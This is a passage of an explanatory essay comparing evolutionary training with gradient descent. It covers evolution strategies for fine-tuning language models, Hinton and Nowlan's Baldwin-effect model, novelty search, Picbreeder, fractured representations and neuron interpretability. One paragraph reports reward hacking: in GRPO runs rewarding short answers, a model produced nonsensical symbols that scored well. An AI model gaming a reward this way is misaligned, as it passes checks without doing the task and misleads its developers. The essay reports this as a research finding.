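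Valiant suggested that evolution produces complex mechanisms through a series of easier targets, each within reach because of the environment and what has already evolved. This closely resembles training on intermediate steps. If the environment rewarded x₁x₂ first and x₁x₂x₃x₄ only later, a parity of four bits would also be easier to evolve.

### Consequences for general intelligence

A learner can be generally intelligent without being able to learn parity. Abbe and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions about cryptography, no efficient method can learn every function that a computer can calculate quickly. People are subject to that limit too. Nobody learns to see the pattern in a 100-bit parity by looking at examples, however many there are, though someone who knows algebra can calculate it.

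The theorems matter more for problems that resemble parity, where nothing works until every part is in place. Checksums and ciphers are designed to have this property. If some important scientific ideas also have it, training on the final outcome alone could miss them, however large the network. The remedies are to supply intermediate goals or to reason exactly about individual cases.

Most problems that people want to solve don't seem to be this hard for gradient descent. With the force measurements, even a formula of the wrong form came close to every observation, so the gradient carried plenty of information. The difficulty there was that a wrong answer scored too well, which is the opposite of what happens with parity. Furman and colleagues argue that because networks learn practical problems so well, those problems must have some property that hard parities lack. One proposal is that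 parts of the calculation correlate with the answer by themselves, as x₁ did in Valiant's evolvable example. Researchers don't yet fully know which problems have this property, so they cannot say in advance whether gradient descent could make a particular discovery.

These theorems limit training, but not everything a trained system can do. A language model that receives 150 examples of a 100-bit parity in its input can write a program for Gaussian elimination, run it and get the answer. The statistical query bound doesn't apply, because the program works with each example exactly. But the model would be using a method it learned from its training text, and these theorems don't determine whether it could have invented elimination if nobody had written about it.

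## Training by evolution instead of gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) are the clearest example of an evolutionary method that behaves like gradient descent. Since 2025, researchers have used them to train language models with billions of weights.

ES keeps one network and improves it in steps. In each step the computer makes a number of copies and adds different random noise to each copy's weights. It scores every copy on the task, then moves the original weights along the average of the noise, with each copy's noise weighted by its score:

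new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise) / σ

Here σ is the scale of the noise, so a copy's weights are the old weights plus σ × noise. The copies are then discarded, and the next step starts with new ones.

We can apply this method to the earlier one-weight network, with output wx, input 2 and correct answer 6. The score is minus the loss, w starts at 0 and σ is 0.5. If the noise for two copies is +1 and −1, their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and their scores are −12.5 and −24.5. Multiplying each score by its noise gives −12.5 and +24.5, which average 6. Dividing by σ gives 12, which is the slope that backpropagation found, with the sign reversed because a score should go up and a loss should go down. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.2, as before.

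The noise values are usually less convenient. With +0.5 and −0.3, the same calculation gives about −1.6, which is the wrong direction. Subtracting the average score from both scores first gives +1.9. Practitioners usually make this correction, which makes the updates much less erratic without changing their average direction.

### Why the weighted average is a gradient

The result for +1 and −1 was no coincidence. Let R(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, and let ε be the noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. The quantity that ES improves is the average score of the whole cloud of copies:

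J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard derivation of its slope. A copy lands at some point x = θ + σε, and J adds up the scores R(x) at all possible points, each multiplied by the probability density p(x) of landing there. Moving θ doesn't change the score at x. It only changes how likely a copy is to land there, so the slope of J depends on the slope of p. For a bell curve centred on θ, that is

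slope of p(x) = p(x) × (x − θ)/σ² = p(x) × ε/σ

Multiplying by R(x) and adding up over all x gives

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) ε]

The ES update replaces the expectation on the right with an average over a limited number of copies. It is therefore approximate gradient ascent on J, a smoothed version of the score, and does not require R itself to have a slope.

Smoothing can make a real difference. Suppose the score is 1 if w is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. At w = 0 the score is flat and ordinary gradient descent has nothing to go on. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies land above 1, and the slope of the smoothed score is 0.24. With σ = 0.1, a copy would need noise ten standard deviations from the mean to score anything, and the slope is below 10⁻²⁰. So ES can see past a flat stretch only if some of its copies reach the other side. (It offers no general way around the parity problem, as the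 theorems on evolvability would lead one to expect.)

Even this difference can disappear when there are many weights. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the expected ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The score needs to be smooth only near the current weights and can have jumps further away. With larger noise, the update also depends on how the score curves, and for some functions the update grows without limit as d increases.

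### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation requires a fixed list of weights and noise distributed around a single centre. Many evolutionary algorithms don't meet these requirements. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and the child can be far from both. Some methods add or remove neurons and connections, which changes the list of weights, so there is no single space in which to compute a gradient. Others keep a diverse population for many generations, including networks that score badly now but might lead to better ones later. Novelty search rewards new behaviour instead of progress on the task. Togelius could still be right to have hopes for methods like these, however well ES works.

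Two papers from 2017 revived interest in both families. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained deep networks with ES and got results comparable to reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks and video games. The method suited large clusters of computers because each machine could recreate the others' noise from a random seed, so the machines only had to exchange scores. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues trained networks of up to about four million weights with a genetic algorithm that used mutation and selection but no crossover or averaging.

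Both papers used networks that were tiny by today's standards, yet ES still seemed to need huge numbers of copies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in Salimans's work at 10,000 or more per step, though Sarkar and colleagues say it was never above 1,440. Most researchers assumed the method could not work with billions of weights.

### Fine-tuning language models

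Qiu and colleagues showed in September 2025 that evolution could further train language models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each step used only 30 copies of the model, with noise of scale σ = 0.001 added to their weights. The copies always wrote their most probable next token, so any difference between their scores came from the noise. The researchers stored random seeds instead of the noise itself and altered the weights one layer at a time, which saved most of the memory that backpropagation needs.

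The main comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of the reinforcement learning recipe that favours above-average attempts. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. The reinforcement learning column shows the best result from five variants.

| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
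| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat reinforcement learning every time, but the margin depended a lot on how well reinforcement learning was implemented. In the first version of the paper, the best reinforcement learning result for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model was 32.5%, and better implementations have since raised it to 43.8%. For the smallest model, reinforcement learning at first scored no more than 0.5%, which Qiu and colleagues took as evidence that ES could teach reasoning to models too weak for reinforcement learning to improve. Better implementations raised that score to 13.5%, nearly closing the gap with ES.

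They also rewarded a model only for keeping its answers short. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols, which scored well, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. This didn't happen in any of their ES runs, even with no penalty. Their explanation is that ES improves the average score of many networks with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to the average. That fits the formula for J, but they had not tested it directly.

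*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code but didn't find the advantage. It compared ES with GRPO on two small models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were 4 points or less. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, which scored 15.2% with ES and 37.6% with GRPO.

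Qiu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same puzzle. Their ES result, 16.8%, is close to Abdi's, but their best reinforcement learning result is less than half of Abdi's. For this model, at least, the two groups' results differ mainly on GRPO. Tuning, training data and test procedures could all contribute to the gap, so ES's win in the first table is weaker evidence than it looks. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a web article from the company behind the research, describes ES as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which seems a fairer summary.

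Abdi and colleagues also found that ES made a model forget. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With ES, its Countdown score had nearly levelled off after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

### How far the weights move

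The forgetting may be related to how ES changes a network. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. After each task, ES had moved the weights between 87 and 107 times as far from where they started as GRPO had, with similar accuracy on the tasks.

Nearly all of that distance was a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the weighted noise doesn't average out to exactly zero, and the leftovers accumulate. Hoy and colleagues derived how far this alone should take the weights:

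distance² = (step size)² × steps × number of weights / copies

For the first task, the formula gives a squared distance of 0.00075² × 100 × 4 billion / 30, or 7,500, so the predicted distance is about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, the predicted and measured distances were both 173. The part of the movement that improved the model is too small to show up in the total.

The method works even though, in a simple linear model of the score, less than a hundred-millionth of each step's squared length lies along the gradient. Movement along the gradient adds up from one update to the next, while the random movement partly cancels. The random movement is also spread over 4 billion weights, and a typical weight changes by only about 0.001. Most of those changes seem to do little harm to performance on the task.

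On these tasks, ES took a much longer route than GRPO but ended up in effectively the same region of good solutions. Hoy and colleagues tested this by blending the final ES and GRPO weights in different proportions. If a region of bad networks lay between the two solutions, some of the blends should have done badly, but none did. Togelius expected evolution to take bolder strokes, but these results give no sign that the longer route took ES to solutions that gradient descent would never reach.

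The random movement does some harm, however. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 steps per task instead of 100 gave the best accuracy on each task separately but damaged what the model had learned earlier in the sequence.

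Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, think that overfitting to small training sets explains the forgetting better than distance does. They found that a small share of the weight changes, the largest ones, accounted for the improvement on the task, that most of the rest had little effect, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 training examples per task. But Hoy and colleagues used the same number and saw no overfitting when they trained on one task at a time, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation.

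Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO improved a model's first attempt more, while ES did more to raise the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 attempts was right. After training on school mathematics problems, the GRPO models did worse than the untrained originals on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Yue and colleagues had reported the same weakness in reinforcement learning.

The advantage might come from variety, because a varied population can solve more problems than identical copies with the same average success rate. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If each tries once, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. Two attempts by a single model with a 50% success rate have only a 75% chance. But training ends with one network, and Ba and colleagues could prove only that the benefit carries over if that network stays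 close enough to the better members of the population.

### Starting from random weights

Every language model in these comparisons had already been pretrained with gradient descent. ES adjusted networks that could already read, write and do some arithmetic, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is why 30 copies were enough. After pretraining, relatively few directions of change in the weights may matter for a new task. These experiments show that evolution can replace the gradient in the last stage of training, which uses a small part of the data. They do not show whether it could also do the pretraining.

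Sarkar and colleagues tried that too, using a faster form of ES called EGGROLL. Ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every weight of every copy, and moving these numbers around takes most of the time. EGGROLL builds the noise for each matrix of weights by multiplying a random column by a random row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Although the noise in each copy is very restricted, the average over many copies isn't. For models with a billion weights and large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

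Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from random weights, predicting text one character at a time. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity came from clipping numbers too large for that format. Backpropagation has no useful slope to work with in such a network, because an integer can't change by a small fraction. The largest run used 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer with the same number and width of layers that they trained by SGD on the same amount of data per step.

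This is evidence that evolution can train a language model from scratch, including kinds of network that gradient descent can't handle directly, but it is weak evidence that evolution is the better method. The two networks had different designs, and developers don't normally train transformers with plain SGD. The evolutionary run also needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two can be enough to fine-tune a pretrained model, but it did far worse than the large populations here, so small populations don't seem to work for training from scratch.

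In the other EGGROLL experiments on language models, Sarkar and colleagues again fine-tuned pretrained models. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. They started from random weights in 16 games and control tasks, but they used small networks and mainly wanted to check that EGGROLL was as good as ordinary ES.

The derivation above doesn't quite apply to EGGROLL, because its noise doesn't follow an ordinary bell curve. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) showed in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that its average update follows the gradient of a smoothed score after a filter has weakened some directions more than others. If the score is a quadratic function of the weights, the filter has no effect and the average update is exactly the gradient. For other functions the filter can have a large effect, and Kaya and Hashemi constructed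 one in which the average update pushes the weights away from the best setting.

They found nothing like that when they tested small blocks of a pretrained language model. They averaged the update over 8,192 random directions and compared it with the gradient from backpropagation, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The results were between 0.980 and 0.984. By their formula for sampling error, 8,192 directions would give about 0.981 to 0.984 even if the true average were exactly the gradient, so the shortfall from 1 is not evidence of a different direction.

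That formula also shows the drawback of estimating the gradient without backpropagation. For a matrix with d weights, the squared error of the ES estimate is roughly d/N times the squared length of the gradient, where N is the number of random directions. These blocks had only 256 weights each. Estimating the gradient of a billion weights equally well would take tens of billions of directions. In practice, ES still works with far less accurate estimates.

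### Natural selection as gradient ascent

ES is an engineered version of evolution in which a computer averages the noise. In nature, organisms live, reproduce and die, and nothing computes an average. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* shows that a lineage of organisms can still follow a gradient.

In the model, an organism's genes are a list of continuous numbers. Suppose that one of these numbers varies across a population in a bell curve with mean m and variance s². Selection multiplies each organism's share of the next generation by its fitness, meaning how many offspring it leaves. If the logarithm of fitness rises with slope g near m, then multiplying the bell curve by fitness gives another bell curve, equally wide but with a new mean:

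new mean = m + s² × g

This is the update rule for gradient ascent, with the population's variance as the step size. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 and the slope is 2. An organism 0.1 above the mean leaves e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as many offspring as one at the mean, and the mean of the next generation rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Mutation then widens the curve a little, which makes the next step larger. To keep the variance small, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the population in each generation, and this random choice turns the process into noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness.

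Each mutation in this model is blind, in the sense Campbell and Togelius mean, and the gradient appears only in the average. But the derivation assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that mutations follow a bell curve, and that the population varies so little that log-fitness is close to a quadratic function across it. Real genes come in discrete variants, and many species reproduce sexually. A full population in the model also contains many lineages, and those on a higher peak gradually outnumber the rest, which has no counterpart in a single run of gradient descent. The result shows that evolution by mutation and selection can be the same kind of process as gradient ascent, but not that it always is.

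Grimmer also estimates how much language people have heard over the course of human evolution. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a single line of parents and children would have heard about 730 billion words, more than twice the number of tokens in GPT-3's training data. This comparison somewhat overstates the training signal evolution got from language. At 25 years to a generation, those years allow only about 4,000 rounds of selection, and each round depended on who had children rather than on how well anyone predicted the next word.

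### Learning that guides evolution

Togelius wanted to combine evolution with learning within a lifetime, and biologists have long thought that the two interact. An animal's ability to learn can change which genes spread, even though its offspring don't inherit what it learned. They call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who independently proposed it in 1896 and 1897.

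To model how selection acts on learning, Grimmer uses young birds that have to learn to recognise predators, where each mistake carries some risk of death. If the risk is 5%, a bird that makes two mistakes before it learns has about a 90% chance of surviving, and one that makes ten has about a 60% chance. Both kinds end up equally skilled, but the first leaves one and a half times as many descendants. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning, not just the final result.

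Genes could help with this by supplying knowledge at birth, as nativists would expect, or a better general way of learning, as empiricists would. If the predators change from one generation to the next, good learning is much more useful than an inborn picture of an alligator. In a stable environment, the inborn picture may be more useful.

The classic demonstration is older and much simpler. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan imagined an organism with 20 connections in its brain, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible arrangements, about a million, is useful, and all the others are equally useless, even those with 19 connections right.

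Evolution alone is very unlikely to find the right arrangement of genes and keep it. In a population of 1,000 with random genes, the arrangement would appear about once in a thousand generations. The organism that had it would then have to mate with one that had different genes, and their offspring would almost certainly lose it.

Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take one of three forms: present, absent or undecided. At the start, about half were undecided, a quarter were right and a quarter wrong. Each organism had 1,000 trials in its lifetime, and in each trial it set its undecided connections at random. If it hit on the right arrangement, it recognised this and stopped. Its fitness was

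1 + 19 × (trials left) / 1,000

so an organism that was right from birth scored about 20 and one that never succeeded scored 1. Organisms with higher fitness were more likely to become parents, and they passed on their original genes, with the undecided ones still undecided.

An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. For the others, the average fitness depends on how much is left to learn:

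| Undecided genes (the rest right) | Arrangements to try | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Without learning, every row but the last would have a fitness of 1. Learning turns this single spike into a slope that selection can climb, much as the noise in ES does, because an organism's fitness becomes an average over random arrangements near its genes instead of the score of one arrangement.

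In the first generation, about three organisms in a thousand have no wrong genes, and most of those still have too many undecided genes to succeed. Even so, some organism should find the answer about once every two generations, compared with once every thousand generations without learning. That organism can be many times fitter than the others, so its genes spread quickly. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong genes had nearly disappeared within a few dozen generations, while many genes stayed undecided. One reason may be that, as the table shows, going from five undecided genes to none raises fitness by only 3%.

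The learning in this model is blind guessing, which is much cruder than gradient descent. It helped because half the problem was small enough to solve by guessing within a lifetime, but it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. With 40 genes instead of 20, only about one organism in 100,000 would start with no wrong genes, and it would typically have about 27 undecided ones, leaving over 100 million arrangements to try in 1,000 trials. The organism must also be able to tell when it has succeeded.

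## Fixed objectives and the quality of what a network represents

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the score gave no guidance until an organism found the answer. A score can also give bad guidance, by rewarding steps that lead away from the answer. Researchers call such an objective deceptive. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, known for their work on evolutionary algorithms, suspect that training towards a fixed objective is a bigger problem than gradient descent itself. They think such training can stop a learner from reaching its goal, and that a learner that does reach it may end up with a badly organised network.

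### A maze that misleads

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres due south of a maze's exit. A passage runs straight north but ends at a wall 3 metres short of the exit. The correct route begins with an 8-metre corridor to the west, which leaves the robot about 12.8 metres from the exit. If training rewards being close to the exit, a robot stuck in the dead end scores much higher than one at the end of that corridor, so evolution keeps the robot in the dead end and discards the other. Gradient descent on the same distance would also lead to the dead end.

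Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley invented, ignores the distance to the exit. It scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest final positions

With k = 2, a robot that ends up in the dead end, where its nearest neighbours stopped 0.1 and 0.3 metres away, has a novelty of 0.2. Another that gets 4 metres down the western corridor, with its nearest neighbours 2 and 3 metres away, has a novelty of 2.5, so selection favours it. Once robots have stopped all along the corridor, only those that go further count as new.

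In 2011 Lehman and Stanley reported evolving small neural networks to steer the robot through a hard maze of this kind. They ran each method 40 times. Novelty search found the exit in 39 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in three. On an easier maze both methods worked, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the other method about 56,000.

The hard maze suited novelty search because it was closed, so a population of robots that kept reaching new places would eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze, and novelty search did about as badly as objective-based search. They had also chosen to measure novelty by a robot's final position, which built in useful knowledge about what matters in a maze.

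### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, had no objective. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site bred the next 15 from them by random changes. Users could publish their pictures, and others could breed new ones from them. Someone who was breeding eggs and got something like a teapot could switch to teapots. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the published ancestors of a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

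Each picture came from its own small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes in a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it for every pixel draws the picture. Some of its neurons compute sines, which repeat, or bell curves, which have the same value at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a single neuron can make a picture repetitive or symmetric. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks, changed their weights and occasionally added neurons and connections.

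Each network draws only one picture, so that picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Nobody could make such a display for a language model. Researchers can also make a picture of each hidden neuron by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used a picture of a skull from Picbreeder to test whether two networks can behave identically and still be very different inside. They rearranged the evolved network that produces the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same layout random weights and trained it by SGD to output the right colour for each pixel, which produced a skull that looks the same.

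The neurons inside the two networks look different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the SGD network, symmetry seems to be missing from all 12 layers before the output, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

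Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture remains a skull. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks the symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and released the full set of examples.

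Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the SGD network has orderly features spread over combinations of neurons, and the contrast remained. It also remained when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They found the same disorder with two other Picbreeder images, and in networks made only of ReLUs.

### Unified and fractured

Kumar and colleagues call disorderly organisation in a network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network uses several mechanisms for a single regularity, such as symmetry or addition, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. A *unified factored representation* has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent things apart.

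Symmetry in a simple function shows the difference. With [z] again meaning z if positive and 0 otherwise, these two networks both draw the V-shaped function y = |x| exactly when their weights are 1:

unified: y = k([x] + [−x])

fractured: y = a[x] + b[−x]

Suppose both networks are trained further on only the positive inputs of a new V with a slope of 1.2, and training can change only k, a and b. In the unified network, k rises to 1.2 and both sides get steeper. In the fractured network, only a changes, and the V becomes lopsided. The unified network is better here only because the new V is symmetric, and the fractured network would be right if the left side was supposed to stay as it was.

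Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains why the two skulls differ. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, so later features were built on it. SGD optimized for the finished picture from the start and learned the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models have the same problem when they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus needs some arithmetic immediately, so the model may develop a makeshift version of arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

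If the hypothesis is right, better organisation should help a network learn new things without losing old ones. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by repeatedly training networks towards a variation of a pattern and back. They trained on only part of the inputs, such as x ≥ 0, then checked whether the network still produced the original pattern on the rest. The fractured V above would pass this test, because b never changes. Networks trained from scratch are usually entangled as well as fractured, and they forgot much more than V networks built by hand to be unified. Picbreeder networks also forgot much less than SGD networks that produced the same images.

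The new patterns in these tests suited the unified networks, and even then gradient descent could break up the unified structure if the new slope of the V was too far from the old one. But Lehman and Stanley also trained fresh networks to copy the unified representations, and these forgot less too. That makes it more likely that the organisation helped, rather than some other peculiarity of evolved networks.

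### Is the objective to blame?

Kumar and colleagues stress that they compared toy networks, and they don't blame SGD as such. They expect other methods, including evolution, to produce fractured networks when they have a single target. Their own comparison can't show which factor matters, because the two skulls differ both in the search method and in whether there was a target:

| | One fixed target | No fixed target |
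|---|---|---|
| Evolution (NEAT) | Often fails, or gives bloated networks | Picbreeder's orderly networks |
| SGD | The disorderly skull | No established method |

In a 2011 experiment, Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve existing Picbreeder images again, using them as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the target matters, although a network can be larger than necessary without being fractured.

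Picbreeder's orderly networks may also owe as much to its users' judgement as to the lack of a target. People like symmetry, and they probably preferred parents whose offspring varied in interesting ways. A weight that opens the mouth doesn't help a network draw a single skull, but it does help when people are choosing among the network's descendants.

Earle and colleagues, who include Togelius and Kumar, replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. In each run, agents (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by default) went through 2,000 sessions of 20 generations and published a picture at the end of each session. They had slightly more of an objective than the human users, because their instructions were to aim for pictures of familiar objects. With the default settings, their archives were less varied than the human one and contained dozens of near-copies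 of some pictures. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities increased the variety, but 10% to 20% of the pictures were then noisy, mostly grey patterns.

The agents produced a rough skull, and its network fell between the two earlier cases. Changing single weights altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left it looking like a skull, but no weight cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. Earle and colleagues find this promising but point out that the comparison with SGD is confounded. NEAT could change the network's wiring while SGD had to keep it fixed, and the two skulls were different pictures. A single skull is also limited evidence.

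Better evidence that gradient descent can produce orderly networks while keeping a fixed target comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026). *Are UFOs Real?* adds a second term to the loss. A separate network learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and the main network is rewarded for activations that are easy to reconstruct, as regular patterns usually are. In a network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than in a network trained without the extra term.

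They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Networks often memorise the training examples of such problems long before they can solve new ones. In one run without the extra term, the transformer learned its examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new problems reliably. With the extra term, the median number of steps fell about twelvefold. That doesn't count the work of training the second network, and nobody knows yet whether the method helps large language models. But the result weakens the case against fixed objectives, since the method added a term to the loss and kept the target fixed.

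### Signs of fracture in language models

The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 three times out of three. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that its mechanisms for adding had merged, or just that it had seen more examples. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but couldn't draw an ape's hand with one.

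Each of these tests has only a handful of trials, and the models are old. Errors like these can also have other causes. An image generator might represent "extra thumb" correctly but have trouble drawing ape hands. Studies of a network's internals are more convincing. Kumar and colleagues report that other researchers found a transformer trained on Othello had learned many narrow rules, each for a few particular squares, instead of one general rule for flipping pieces. The orbit-predicting transformer seems to have had a similar problem, since its implied law of gravity changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

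Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to harm models most at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data. The proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim, because they came from systems built on networks that gradient descent had trained towards fixed objectives. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which fracture makes models less reliable or makes them need more data.

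### Neurons that people can read

Kumar and colleagues also cited findings that many individual neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Kumar and colleagues thought this was probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement.

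In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread most of these neurons. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks apparently unrelated jobs mostly develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

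In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a description based on neurons can be as sparse as one based on the artificial features that researchers train separate models to extract.

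Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire supported the essay with measurements of another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, which a second model could use to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

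A network can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that other researchers doubted Cammarata's essay itself. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is understood, and Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch.

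These findings are evidence against one kind of entanglement, in which single neurons mix unrelated concepts, but we can learn much less from them about fracture. In the fractured V network above, one neuron handles the right side and the other the left. Each neuron's role is easy to see, but the network is still fractured because nothing in it connects the two sides. A language model could likewise have one readable neuron for counting pencils and another for counting chickens. Sheppard and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish describing representations from evaluating them.

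Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. That could mean the model stores the fact several times, as the fracture hypothesis predicts, or that the neurons are parts of one mechanism.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to check whether a model uses the same weights for a concept wherever it comes up. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers find the parts of a model that matter for one fact in one task, such as a multiple-choice question about a country's capital, then disable them and test whether the model also gets worse at the same fact in other tasks. A model with a single representation of the fact should get worse at those too. They call this overlap "entanglement", although in Kumar's terms it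 would be a sign of unity.

The title suggests that a model's knowledge depends on the task, which would fit the fracture hypothesis. But the paper compares pairs of tasks only for capitals and official languages, in one model with 7 billion weights. Nobody seems to have compared two large models that behave alike but learned in different ways, as Kumar and colleagues did with two networks that draw the same skull.

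## Learning that continues after training

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it. A network that instead keeps learning by gradient descent from whatever it encounters tends to forget old tasks, as Lehman and Stanley's pattern-drawing networks did, or to gradually lose the ability to learn new ones.

### Forgetting old tasks

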